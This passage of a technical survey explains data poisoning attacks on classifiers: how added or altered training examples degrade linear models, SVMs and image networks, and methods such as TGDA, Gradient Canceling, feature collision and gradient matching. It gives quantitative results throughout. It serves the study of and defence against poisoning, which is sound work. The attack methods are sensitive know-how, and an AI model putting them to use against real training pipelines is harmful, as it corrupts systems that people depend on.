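The error before poisoning does not predict the damage well. Adult has by far the highest clean error, but poisoning adds only about three points. Suya and colleagues made the last dataset by removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary. This lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but the poisoned error was still 33.3%.

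Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the error by more than the poisoning rate, here three points. That threshold matches the theoretical limit on overall damage when the attacker only adds examples, which is half the limit when the attacker can also alter existing ones. With 3% poison, a developer who had enough data and could find the linear classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels would lose at most about three points of accuracy.

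The Enron result is about ten times that limit. One reason is that a support vector machine minimises total loss, which can differ greatly from the number of mistakes. A poisoned point 100 units on the wrong side of the boundary has a hinge loss of 101. Fifty clean emails just on the wrong side have a combined loss of little more than 50, so training may produce a classifier that misclassifies all fifty to get the one poisoned point right. Enron also has more features (5,116 word counts) than training emails, so it doesn't have enough data for the guarantee to apply.

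### How a few distant points move the boundary

A simple linear classifier shows why distance matters. Suppose it has one feature and assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. The training set has 50 negative examples averaging −2 and 50 positive ones averaging +2, and each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 0, and about 2.3% of new inputs are misclassified.

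The attacker adds three points and labels them positive. If he puts them at −50, the positive average becomes

(50 × 2 + 3 × (−50)) / 53 = −0.94

and the boundary moves to the midpoint of −2 and −0.94, which is −1.47. Nearly 30% of negative inputs lie to the right of that, so the overall error rises to about 15%. The effect depends heavily on how far out he can go:

| Position of the three poisons | Positive average | Boundary | Overall error |
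|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.00 | 0 | 2.3% |
| −5 | 1.60 | −0.20 | 2.5% |
| −50 | −0.94 | −1.47 | 15% |
| −80 | −2.64 | −2.32, with the classes reversed | 69% |

At −80, the positive average is further left than the negative one, so the classifier labels nearly every positive input negative.

With the poisons at −50, the new errors occur between −1.47 and 0, almost 50 units away. If the classifier instead took a majority vote among the training examples in each neighbourhood, these three points would do no harm, because practically no test inputs fall near −50. But a linear classifier has one boundary for all inputs, and every training example can affect its position. Poison can therefore cause errors without outweighing the clean data around the misclassified inputs. Clean examples throughout the training set help hold the boundary in place, but a distant poison can affect it as much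 as many ordinary examples.

The shared boundary can also make a targeted attack easier to notice. In this example, misclassifying one negative input at −1 requires moving the boundary past −1, which raises the overall error to about 8%. But with thousands of features, the attacker may be able to tilt the boundary in a direction that affects few other inputs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) deals with such attacks.

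Support vector machines are sensitive to distance for a related reason. When a poisoned point has a positive hinge loss, the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is the input, apart from the sign, so a point ten times as far from the origin has ten times the effect on the gradient. Biggio and colleagues found no upper limit to the loss a single point could cause in a linear support vector machine, so they had to restrict how far it could move from the training data.

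### Separation, spread and room for poison

Suya and colleagues work out exactly the most damaging attack on a support vector machine with one feature. Their two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The attacker may put poison anywhere between −u and u. The weight can only be +1 or −1, so training can shift the boundary or swap the two sides but can't shrink the weight toward zero. They prove that the attacker can do the most damage using only poison labeled positive at −u and poison labeled negative at u.

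With the same class averages of −2 and +2, the same standard deviation of 1, and 3% poison, the formula gives a boundary shift of only 0.12 if the sides don't swap. The error then rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Moving the poison further out doesn't change this shift, because the gradient with respect to b has the same size at any distance.

If the sides do swap, the error jumps to 97.7%. This happens when the swapped classifier has the lower total loss. On clean data, its average hinge loss is 3.00, compared with 0.08 for the normal classifier. But each poison at the edge has a loss of 1 + u under the normal classifier and none under the swapped one. The swap therefore lowers the total loss when

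0.03 × (1 + u) > 2.92

which requires u to be above about 96. Doubling the poison to 6% brings this down to about 48. With 3% poison and the class averages at −1 and +1, the threshold is about 53. Doubling the standard deviation while leaving the averages at −2 and +2 lowers it to about 88. Less separation, more spread and a larger permitted region all make the swap easier. The exact thresholds don't carry over to ordinary training, where the weight can take any value.

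Real datasets have many features, but a linear classifier reduces each input to one score. Suya and colleagues use the weights of the classifier trained on clean data and measure three things along that score: the distance between the two class averages, the standard deviation within the classes, and the range of scores that permitted poison could have. They also prove an upper limit on the error after the best possible attack. For the hinge loss, it is

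clean loss + ε × (1 + range)

where ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean set. The proof takes a few steps. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error can't exceed its average loss on clean data. Adding the loss on the poison can only make the total larger. Training chose this classifier because it had the lowest total, so the clean classifier's total on the same data must be at least as high. And the clean classifier's loss on each poison is at most 1 + range.

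With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison, the formula gives an error limit of 20% when the range is 4. When the range is 40, the limit is 128%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The formula can therefore show that some datasets are safe, but a high limit doesn't show that a dataset is vulnerable.

### How well this explains the measurements

Suya and colleagues calculated the values below for the support vector machines, using the test inputs that the clean classifier gets right.

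| Dataset | Increase in points | Separation, in standard deviations | Range of permitted poison, as a multiple of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | about 4 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | about 4 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | about 3 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | about 7 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | about 20 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | about 100 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 33.1 | 1.18 | about 100 |

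The results broadly fit this explanation. The three robust datasets have well-separated classes and little room for poison, while the Enron datasets have poorly separated classes and a lot of room for it. The type of feature probably contributes, because pixel values have a fixed range and word counts have no natural maximum.

The finer ordering of the datasets fits less well. Dogfish is better separated than the 4s and 9s, but its error rises more, presumably because its poisoned points can be placed in a larger region. With logistic regression, Adult is slightly less separated than Dogfish (4.62 standard deviations against 5.03), yet its error rises by only 2.5 points against 6.8. Adult also fits only because Suya and colleagues left out the test inputs that the clean classifier gets wrong. When they included those inputs, the measurements tracked the final error on Adult but not the increase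 in error. The seven datasets also overlap, since three come from the same collection of digits and two from the same emails.

Changing the features of a single dataset is a better test. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from several neural networks, including one network saved at different stages of its training. Better networks separated the classes more clearly and left less room for poison, and the attacks did less damage. The increase in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio. Because the ratios rose together, this experiment can't show which one mattered. Suya and colleagues also report that varying one factor at a time for the 1s and 7s gradually changed their vulnerability, but they call this result preliminary and don't claim it establishes causation.

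Filtering provides another test because it shrinks the region where poison is permitted and leaves the clean data mostly unchanged. Suya and colleagues protected Enron with two filters. One removes examples far from their class average, and the other measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages. The filters reduced the range of permitted poison from about 100 times the separation between the classes to about nine times, while the separation stayed at 1.18 standard deviations. Poison then raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, an increase of 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 points without the filters.

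That is a modest improvement for such a large reduction in range. The 4s and 9s have similar room for poison, about seven times the separation, but their error rises by only 6.6 points. The most likely reason is that their classes are nearly four times as far apart relative to their spread. On Enron, many legitimate emails and spam messages have similar scores, so a small shift in the boundary can misclassify many of them.

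Filters also differ in how much they restrict the attacker. Koh and colleagues found it essential to limit each point's distance from its class average, because a poisoned point placed far enough away can change the classifier arbitrarily. Adding a filter that measures distance along the line between the two averages reduced the error by a few more percentage points. Without that second filter, 1% poison raised the error on the 1s and 7s from 0.7% to 4%. The nearest-neighbour filter did almost nothing against tightly clustered poison. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, can make the attack more damaging because the classifier is less able to fit the few poisoned points. Their loss then stays high, and they keep influencing the boundary.

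### Newer results for logistic regression

In recent attacks, the same proportion of poison still does very different amounts of damage on different datasets. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tested eight datasets with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. Poison amounting to 5% of the clean training set reduced accuracy by 1.4 points on Biopsy (breast cancer diagnoses), 13.2 points on Banknote (counterfeit notes) and 26.0 points on Spambase (another spam dataset). Raising the poison to 20% increased the drop on Banknote to 28.7 points but hardly changed the result on Spambase.

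Costa and colleagues suggest the differences may depend on how far the clean examples lie from the boundary, how easily poison can change the weights, and whether the permitted region allows combinations of features that never occur in clean data. These factors are close to those Suya and colleagues identified. Costa and colleagues didn't measure their suggested factors, and they say their results don't establish a general rule about which datasets are vulnerable.

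They don't know whether stronger attacks exist, either. They also gave a solver up to an hour per run to find the best possible attack and prove it was optimal, but none of the 128 runs produced a proof. For Biopsy with 5% poison, the solver showed only that no attack could raise the training loss more than 62% above the level reached by the best attack found. For Spambase, the limit was 6%. The loss of accuracy on Biopsy may therefore be small partly because the attack was not the strongest possible.

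## Neural networks: how much poison lowers overall accuracy

A neural network can bend its decision boundary around a few odd examples, so crude poison harms it much less than it harms a linear classifier. In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They added 3% poison with systematically wrong labels, such as 3s labelled "7". Logistic regression lost 1.5 points of accuracy. A small convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters before classifying it, lost 0.01 points, or one test image. A later attack used the same amount of better-designed poison and lowered the accuracy of a network of the same kind by nearly six points.

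### Random wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correctly labelled images and added copies of them with labels drawn at random from all the classes.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Randomly labelled share of the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99.0% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 85% |
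| ImageNet | 5 | 83.3% | 70% |

These are the results for the best network on each dataset. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its figure counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's top five. Simpler classifiers did worse. A perceptron, which has only one layer, reached about 40% accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one.

The random labels do so little harm because they make the network less confident without favouring any particular wrong answer. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. For one image, the gradient of this loss with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label. With ten classes and a random label, each class is the label one time in ten, so the average gradient is the probability minus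 0.1. Random labels therefore push every class's probability towards 10% on average.

With α random labels for each clean one, the gradients for an image cancel at these probabilities:

correct class: (1 + α/10) / (1 + α)

each wrong class: (α/10) / (1 + α)

At α = 10, the correct class gets 18.2% of the labels and each of the others gets 9.1%. At α = 100, the shares are 10.9% and 9.9%. The network predicts the most probable class, so even the smaller difference is enough for a correct prediction if it can be learned in training.

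Counting labels gives the same result. Suppose CIFAR-10's 5,000 clean pictures of dogs come with 50,000 randomly labelled copies. About 5,000 of the copies are labelled "dog" by chance, so there are about 10,000 correct labels and about 5,000 for each of the nine wrong classes. An attacker who labelled every copy "cat" would need just over 5,000 copies to outnumber the correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues tested something close to this on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, by making one wrong label increasingly more common than the others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that label was nearly as common as the correct one.

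Random labels cancel only on average, but each training step uses a batch of just 128 examples. At α = 100, a batch contains only one or two clean labels, and the random ones don't cancel exactly. Larger batches made the networks more robust. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by writing the average effect of the noise into the loss function, accuracy didn't fall as α rose.

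The developer also needs more clean data as the noise grows. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. This roughly fivefold increase is close to what the rule for random label noise in two classes would suggest. Under that rule, the number of examples grows with the inverse square of the gap between right and wrong answers. Here the gap is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of examples should grow as (1 + α)² and the number of clean ones as 1 + α, which would be a 4.6-fold increase in clean labels from α = 10 to α = 50.

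The damage also depended on how closely the noisy images resembled the training data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only half as much accuracy when the randomly labelled images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Images of pure static had no noticeable effect in any quantity. This is the reverse of the linear case, where the poison farthest from the real data did the most damage. A flexible network can fit static without changing how it classifies photographs.

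Rolnick and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) at every noise level and kept the best result. A developer without a clean test set couldn't choose the learning rate as well. They also point out that their noise was not adversarial. Random labels appear in every part of the feature space but almost never outnumber the correct labels anywhere, so wide coverage alone doesn't lower accuracy.

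### Optimised images added to the training set

Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack chooses the poisoned images by calculation. It rests on the same formula as the early attacks on support vector machines, which estimates how a small change to the poison would move the trained parameters. Multiplying that movement by the gradient of the loss on held-out images gives the effect on accuracy:

change in held-out loss ≈ −(held-out gradient) · H⁻¹ · (change in the poison's gradient)

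The Hessian, H, has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a network with ten million parameters it would have 100 trillion entries. Lu and colleagues avoid writing it out by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of H with one list of numbers at a time. Each product takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient.

Lu and colleagues generate the poisons with a second neural network, which takes ordinary training images with their labels and outputs altered images. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), adjusts this network's parameters for one step to make the poison more damaging, gives the classifier 20 steps to adapt, and repeats. Because the attack optimises the network instead of each poison separately, producing more poisons takes no more time. TGDA needed 75 hours for the small MNIST network, while an older method that optimises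 each poison separately needed 2,153. At the end, Lu and colleagues retrained the classifier from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Drop from wrong labels | Drop from the best older attack | Drop from TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
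| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

The drops are in percentage points, and the poison is always 3% of the clean training images. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network of a widely used design.

On CIFAR-10, 1,050 poisoned images caused ResNet-18 to misclassify 554 more of the 10,000 test images. This drop of about 5.5 percentage points exceeds the roughly three points that an ideal learner could lose from 3% added poison. On MNIST, 1,260 poisoned images caused the convolutional network to misclassify only 111 more test images. As with linear classifiers, clean accuracy does not reliably predict the damage. ResNet-18 is far more accurate than the small network on CIFAR-10 but loses more accuracy when poisoned.

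One of the older attacks raised the MNIST network's accuracy by 0.4 points. That attack uses poison chosen to raise the loss on the whole training set, including the poison itself. A network can have a high loss on the poison and still classify ordinary test images well.

The accuracy loss from TGDA grew much more slowly than the amount of poison. In later tests, raising the poison from 3% to 10% increased ResNet-18's loss of accuracy only from 5.5 to 6.3 points. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the loss reached 17.2 points. These experiments couldn't show whether networks resist indiscriminate poisoning or whether the attack was weak.

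### Imperceptible changes to existing images

Unlearnable examples are images altered to stop others from training on them, but they lose nearly all their effect when some of the training data remain clean. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, make them by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale and keeping the correct label.

Huang and colleagues poison images by making them easy rather than hard to classify. They train a network briefly, adjust the pixels to lower its loss on each image, and repeat both steps until the network makes almost no errors on the altered images. An image with almost no loss has almost no gradient, so it contributes hardly anything to later training.

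The changes can differ from image to image, or every image in a class can carry the same faint pattern. With a shared pattern, the network learns that a certain texture means "dog" and learns little about what dogs look like. It then classifies test images poorly because they don't carry the pattern. When Huang and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 19.93% with individual changes and 16.42% with shared ones, compared with 10% for random guessing.

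They then altered only part of the training set, choosing the images at random, and compared the results with simply deleting those images.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy, individual changes | Accuracy, shared pattern | Accuracy with those images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
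| 80% | 86.85% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.42% | – |

Unless all the images were altered, altering them did less harm than deleting them. With 80% altered, a network trained on only the 10,000 remaining clean photographs reached 84.3% accuracy, and adding the 40,000 altered ones raised this to about 87%. The altered images don't pull the parameters towards wrong answers, so the clean images don't have to counteract them. A network that relies on the hidden pattern misclassifies the clean images, so training has to make it learn what the photographs show.

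Concentrating the changes in one class lowered accuracy more. Huang and colleagues altered only the 5,000 pictures of birds, which are 10% of the training set. With the shared pattern, the network misclassified almost every bird in the test set, while the other nine classes were hardly affected. Birds make up a tenth of the test images, so this lowers overall accuracy by nearly ten points. Altering a random 20% of the training images, twice as many, lowered it by less than one point.

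They found the same with faces. In a training set of 10,575 people, they altered the photographs of 50. The network recognised clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. This supports the idea that an attack succeeds where it overwhelms the local clean data. But the system was still good at telling whether two photographs showed the same person for the 50, though less so than for the rest, because the feature extractor had learned from the other 10,525 people. Clean data in one part of the feature space can therefore help in another, so the regions are not fully independent.

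Some training methods also reduce the effect of these changes. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss, brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to about 79%, even when every training image was poisoned and the poison could change each image slightly more.

### The amount of poison a chosen bad classifier needs

One can find out how much poison is necessary by picking the parameters of a bad classifier and calculating how much poison would make training settle on them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a minimum for this amount that can be computed without any training.

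Let w be the chosen parameters, g the average gradient of the clean data at w, and ε the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Training can settle at w only if the poison cancels the clean gradient:

g + ε × (average gradient of the poison) = 0

Logistic regression shows why this may take a lot of poison. An example's margin is m = y × (w·x), where y is +1 or −1 and the constant b is now one of the weights. The margin is positive when w classifies the example correctly. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is −y × x / (1 + e^m). Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching weight and adding up the products gives a single number for the example:

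w · gradient = −m / (1 + e^m)

This number measures how the loss would change if all the weights grew by the same factor. It is positive for a misclassified example, whose loss would rise, and negative for a correctly classified one, whose loss would fall.

| Margin m | w · gradient |
|---|---|
| −5 | 4.97 |
| −1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1.28 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.03 |

When w misclassifies many clean examples by a wide margin, the average of w·g over the clean data is positive. The poisoned examples have to supply an equal negative amount. No example can contribute a value below about −0.28, which it reaches at a margin of 1.28. At larger margins, the classifier fits the example so well that its gradient shrinks toward zero. This limits how strongly each poisoned example can pull in the direction the attacker needs, however far out he places it.

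The exact limit is W(1/e) ≈ 0.278, where W(z) is the number u that solves u × e^u = z. So the attacker needs

ε ≥ (w·g) / 0.278

If w·g is 0.014, the minimum is 5%, or 500 poisons for 10,000 clean examples. If w·g is 0.14, it is 50%.

This amount is also enough for logistic regression if the attacker can use any input. He puts all the poison at one point, in the direction of g from the origin, at the distance where its margin is 1.28. The poison's gradient then cancels g exactly. Parameters with zero gradient always minimise this loss, so w minimises the loss on the poisoned training set.

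Lu and colleagues checked the formula on 200 points in four tight clusters, which logistic regression normally classifies perfectly. They chose parameters that misclassify every point. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only once the poison reached the calculated threshold.

### The same errors at a lower price

The threshold applies to one choice of parameters, and other parameters may make the same mistakes with less poison. If w classifies 90% of the clean examples correctly with a margin of 3 and misclassifies the other 10% with a margin of −2, then w·g is about 0.048 and the attacker needs at least 17% poison. Halving every weight keeps the sign of every score, so the classifier makes the same predictions, but the margins shrink to 1.5 and −1. This makes w·g about −0.17, and the threshold falls to zero.

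A threshold of zero means that any amount of poison, however small, can produce those parameters. When w·g is negative, the attacker needs examples with a positive value of w · gradient, which has no upper limit. For one poisoned example with a margin of −1,000, the value is about 1,000. A few extremely distant points can therefore balance a very large clean dataset.

The threshold can be low even when w misclassifies every clean example. If it does so with a margin of −0.028, w·g is about 0.014 and the threshold is 5%. But the poison must have a margin of 1.28, so its score has to be about 46 times as large as those of the clean examples. That might be possible with word counts, but there may be no image with such a score. When the attacker's inputs are limited, the threshold is still the minimum amount of poison required, but that amount may not be enough.

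With more than two classes, the constant 0.278 becomes W((c − 1)/e), where c is the number of classes. For ten classes it is 1.10, which lowers the threshold to about a quarter of its two-class value. In a neural network, the formula covers only the last layer, and the poison must also cancel the clean gradient in every earlier layer. Even if the gradient is zero at the chosen parameters, training may not end there, because the loss can have many minima, as well as points with zero gradient that are not minima. An attacker with less poison than the threshold therefore can't make training end at the chosen parameters, and one with more may still fail.

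### Gradient Canceling

Changing a network's parameters directly can lower its accuracy far more than poisoning its training data does, even when the parameters move less. Lu and colleagues used an existing method that changes the parameters in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Moving the small MNIST convolutional network's parameters by 50% of their overall size lowered its accuracy by 24.8 points. TGDA had moved the same network's parameters by 74% but lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points. The poison had moved the parameters far enough, but mostly in directions that did little harm.

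Their new attack, Gradient Canceling, takes the ruined network's parameters as its target. It keeps them fixed and adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until the poison's gradient comes as close as possible to cancelling the clean gradient. The images keep their original labels. Because the parameters don't change during this search, the attacker doesn't have to predict the outcome of training repeatedly, but does need to know the clean training data and the network's design. Lu and colleagues then retrained each network from scratch.

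| Dataset and classifier | TGDA, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Ruined network used as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.5 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
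| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

All the figures are drops in percentage points, and the poison is again relative to the clean training images.

The MNIST figures come from poisoned images whose pixel values could fall outside the range of a real image. Keeping pixels within that range roughly halved the drop in accuracy in most cases. With this limit, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional network. The ResNet results appear alongside the unrestricted MNIST results, so they may also overstate what an attacker could do with valid images.

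Lu and colleagues reduced the damage further with Sever, a filter that removes training examples whose gradients stand out from the rest. With valid pixels and 3% poison, the convolutional network still lost 4.4 points after filtering, four times as much as TGDA had caused it to lose without a filter.

Several attacks on the linear datasets had similar results, but this is only weak evidence that no stronger attack exists. In 2022, two quite different methods each lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.79 points. Gradient Canceling then lowered it by four times as much with valid images and eight times as much without that restriction.

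Accuracy begins to fall well below the threshold. For the ResNet-18 parameters in the table, Lu and colleagues report a threshold of 129%, calculated with the two-class constant, which predicted their results better. The minimum they prove for ten classes is about 33%. With 3% poison, training could not have reached the chosen parameters, but it ended at others that were also bad. The network lost 13.7 points of accuracy, compared with the 21.7 it would have lost at the chosen parameters. Poison at the reported threshold brought all five classifiers within about two points of the intended drop in accuracy, but much smaller amounts caused most of the damage.

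In the task with independent regions, 3% of added poison could cause only about three percentage points of error. Here, 1,050 poisoned images made ResNet-18 misclassify about 1,370 more test images out of 10,000. They must have changed parameters that affect many inputs at once, since there were far too few of them to outnumber the clean images around each error. Lowering overall accuracy therefore still requires wide influence, but in a neural network the attacker can get some of that influence without placing poison everywhere. The returns diminish quickly, though, and using 33 times as much poison on ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by less than five additional percentage points.

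### New poison at every training step

In all these attacks, the attacker finishes making the poison before the final training run begins. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier removed that restriction in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). Their attacker sees the network's current parameters at every step and adds newly made images to the next batch. He can't see the clean images in that batch, but he has a separate sample of similar ones.

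The attack adapts an earlier one against distributed training, in which many computers calculate gradients and send them to a central one. A malicious computer can send any numbers as its gradient, and researchers already knew that such false gradients can ruin a neural network. An attacker who can submit only images has less freedom, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network. There may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants.

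He therefore looks for the closest match. In the most successful version, he calculates the average gradient on his own sample and how much each entry varies from image to image. He shifts each entry away from the average by a certain multiple of its variation. Then he adjusts the pixels of his poisons until their gradient resembles the shifted one, keeping every pixel value within the range of a real image.

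The attack targeted a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by plain gradient descent. With 1% of each batch poisoned, training broke down in three out of four runs, and accuracy fell to chance. A defence that discards unusual gradients didn't always help. When it was set to tolerate 10% bad examples, 5% poison still did severe damage. In the published version, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe the set-up as a worst case and contrast the result with a 2023 attack that needed at least 80% poison and did less damage than false gradients do.

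The 1% here is not comparable with 1% of a fixed dataset, because the attacker makes new images for every batch. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data, so over a full run he would submit about half as many different poisons as there are clean images. He also adjusts the poisons at each step, so he never has to predict how the model's parameters will change, which is the main difficulty for someone who plants images on a website and waits.

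The training method also made a large difference. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, scales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so a few extreme examples can't move the parameters far. When the network was trained with Adam, 1% poison lowered its best validation accuracy from 67.1% to about 66.3%. Even 20% poison lowered it only to 61% to 63%, depending on the version of the attack, though the network took between 17 and 34 passes to reach its best accuracy instead of four. Bouaziz and colleagues also attacked a small vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier that developers usually train with methods like Adam. It was vulnerable too, but the attack needed more poison and was far less successful.

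## One chosen image: attacks with a few to a few hundred poisons

An attacker who wants a network to misclassify one known image may need to alter only one training image. Researchers first showed this in 2017, when the developer had frozen the feature extractor and trained only the last layer, which made the attack easier. Later attacks took about 50 poisons when the developer retrained every layer, and about 500 when the developer trained the network from scratch.

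### One altered image and a frozen feature extractor

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used Inception v3, an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs. They froze all but its last layer and trained that layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of these 591 (57%), they found an invisibly small change to one training image that made the retrained classifier get the test image wrong. Changing two training images worked for 77% of the 591, and changing ten, or 0.56% of the training set, worked for all but one.

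The search uses the same formula as the early attacks on support vector machines, with the target's loss in place of the loss on held-out data. Each of the n training images has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so with ten times as many images, the same alteration has about a tenth of the effect if nothing else changes. Koh and Liang expected their attack to become harder as the training set grows.

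The attack moved the altered images in directions of feature space where the clean images hardly vary and so barely constrain the parameters. The altered images moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about the full average distance when measured in feature space.

Changing one training image could also affect several inputs. Koh and Liang chose 30 photographs of the same dog and flipped the classifier's answer on 16 of them this way. The image they changed showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image, so it had an unusually strong influence.

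The clean images that support a prediction don't all resemble the target, though. Some of the training images that most helped the classifier recognise a fish in one test image showed dogs, with very different features. So the clean data that an attacker has to outweigh is only roughly "around the target".

### Feature collision

A year later, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked the same dog-and-fish classifier with one added image and succeeded every time. They used feature collision, which makes an image that looks like one class but has nearly the same features as the target. If t is the target and b is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants, the poison is the image x that minimises

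‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features that the frozen network computes for x. The first term is small when the poison's features match the target's. The second is small when the poison's pixels match the ordinary picture's, and β sets how much that matters. The attacker starts from b and alternates between two steps, one that brings the features closer to the target's and one that pulls the pixels back towards b.

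Shafahi and colleagues tried this attack on 1,099 test images, one at a time, and it worked every time. Each attack used one poison image, which was 0.06% of the 1,801-image training set. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

One poison was enough here because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, 1,800 of them clean. The features of the clean images can span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions, leaving at least 248 in which no clean training image has a component. If the poison has a component in those dimensions, training can adjust the weights there to change the poison's score without changing the score of any clean training image. The target has nearly the same features as the poison, so its score changes too.

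This fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding that the poison turned the decision boundary a lot, by an average of 23 degrees, but hardly affected accuracy. The turn must have been mostly in directions that matter little for other images. Such directions don't have to be completely empty of clean data. When they added 900 cats as a third class, the 2,700 clean images could have spanned all 2,048 dimensions, but one poison still worked on all 100 targets they tried. They caution that other tasks with a frozen extractor won't generally allow a 100% success rate.

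### Why one poison fails when every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues next attacked a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, which then trained for ten more passes with all its layers free to change. They made a picture of a frog whose features matched those of a target airplane and added it to the training set with the label "frog". Training on this poison corrected the flaw in the feature extractor that had given two very different images similar features. Afterward, the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the target's were still among those of the other airplanes. The decision boundary in the last layer had hardly moved.

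To make the poisons harder to separate from the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each one, taking 30% of each pixel value from the target and 70% from an ordinary picture. They also used many different pictures, so that no single change to the extractor would separate all of the poisons from the target. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, they made the network label a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. When they tried to get airplanes labeled as frogs, they succeeded with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 that the network had classified with the least confidence, an early sign that some targets are easier to attack than others.

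In the successful attacks the boundary again stayed in place, but this time the target's features moved across it with those of the poisons. The attack failed if the poisons all came from one picture, if they lacked the faint copy of the target, or if the attacker skipped the step that matches features. The figure of 50 is also for a network trained first on clean data, with the poisons added only for the last ten passes.

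### Gradient matching

A network trained from scratch is harder to attack because the attacker can't know what features it will develop. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) was the first clean-label attack to succeed against such networks. It simulates a few training steps, measures how the poison's pixels affect the target's loss afterwards, adjusts the pixels, and repeats this across many partly trained networks. According to *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), preparing one attack this way takes about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training data.

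Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper method, called gradient matching. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a certain photograph of an otter as a Labrador. If he could add that photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador", each pass through the data would include its gradient, and training would steadily lower the loss on that pair. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but he can alter genuine photographs of Labradors so that their gradients add up to one that points the same way. He looks for small pixel changes that minimise

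1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖)

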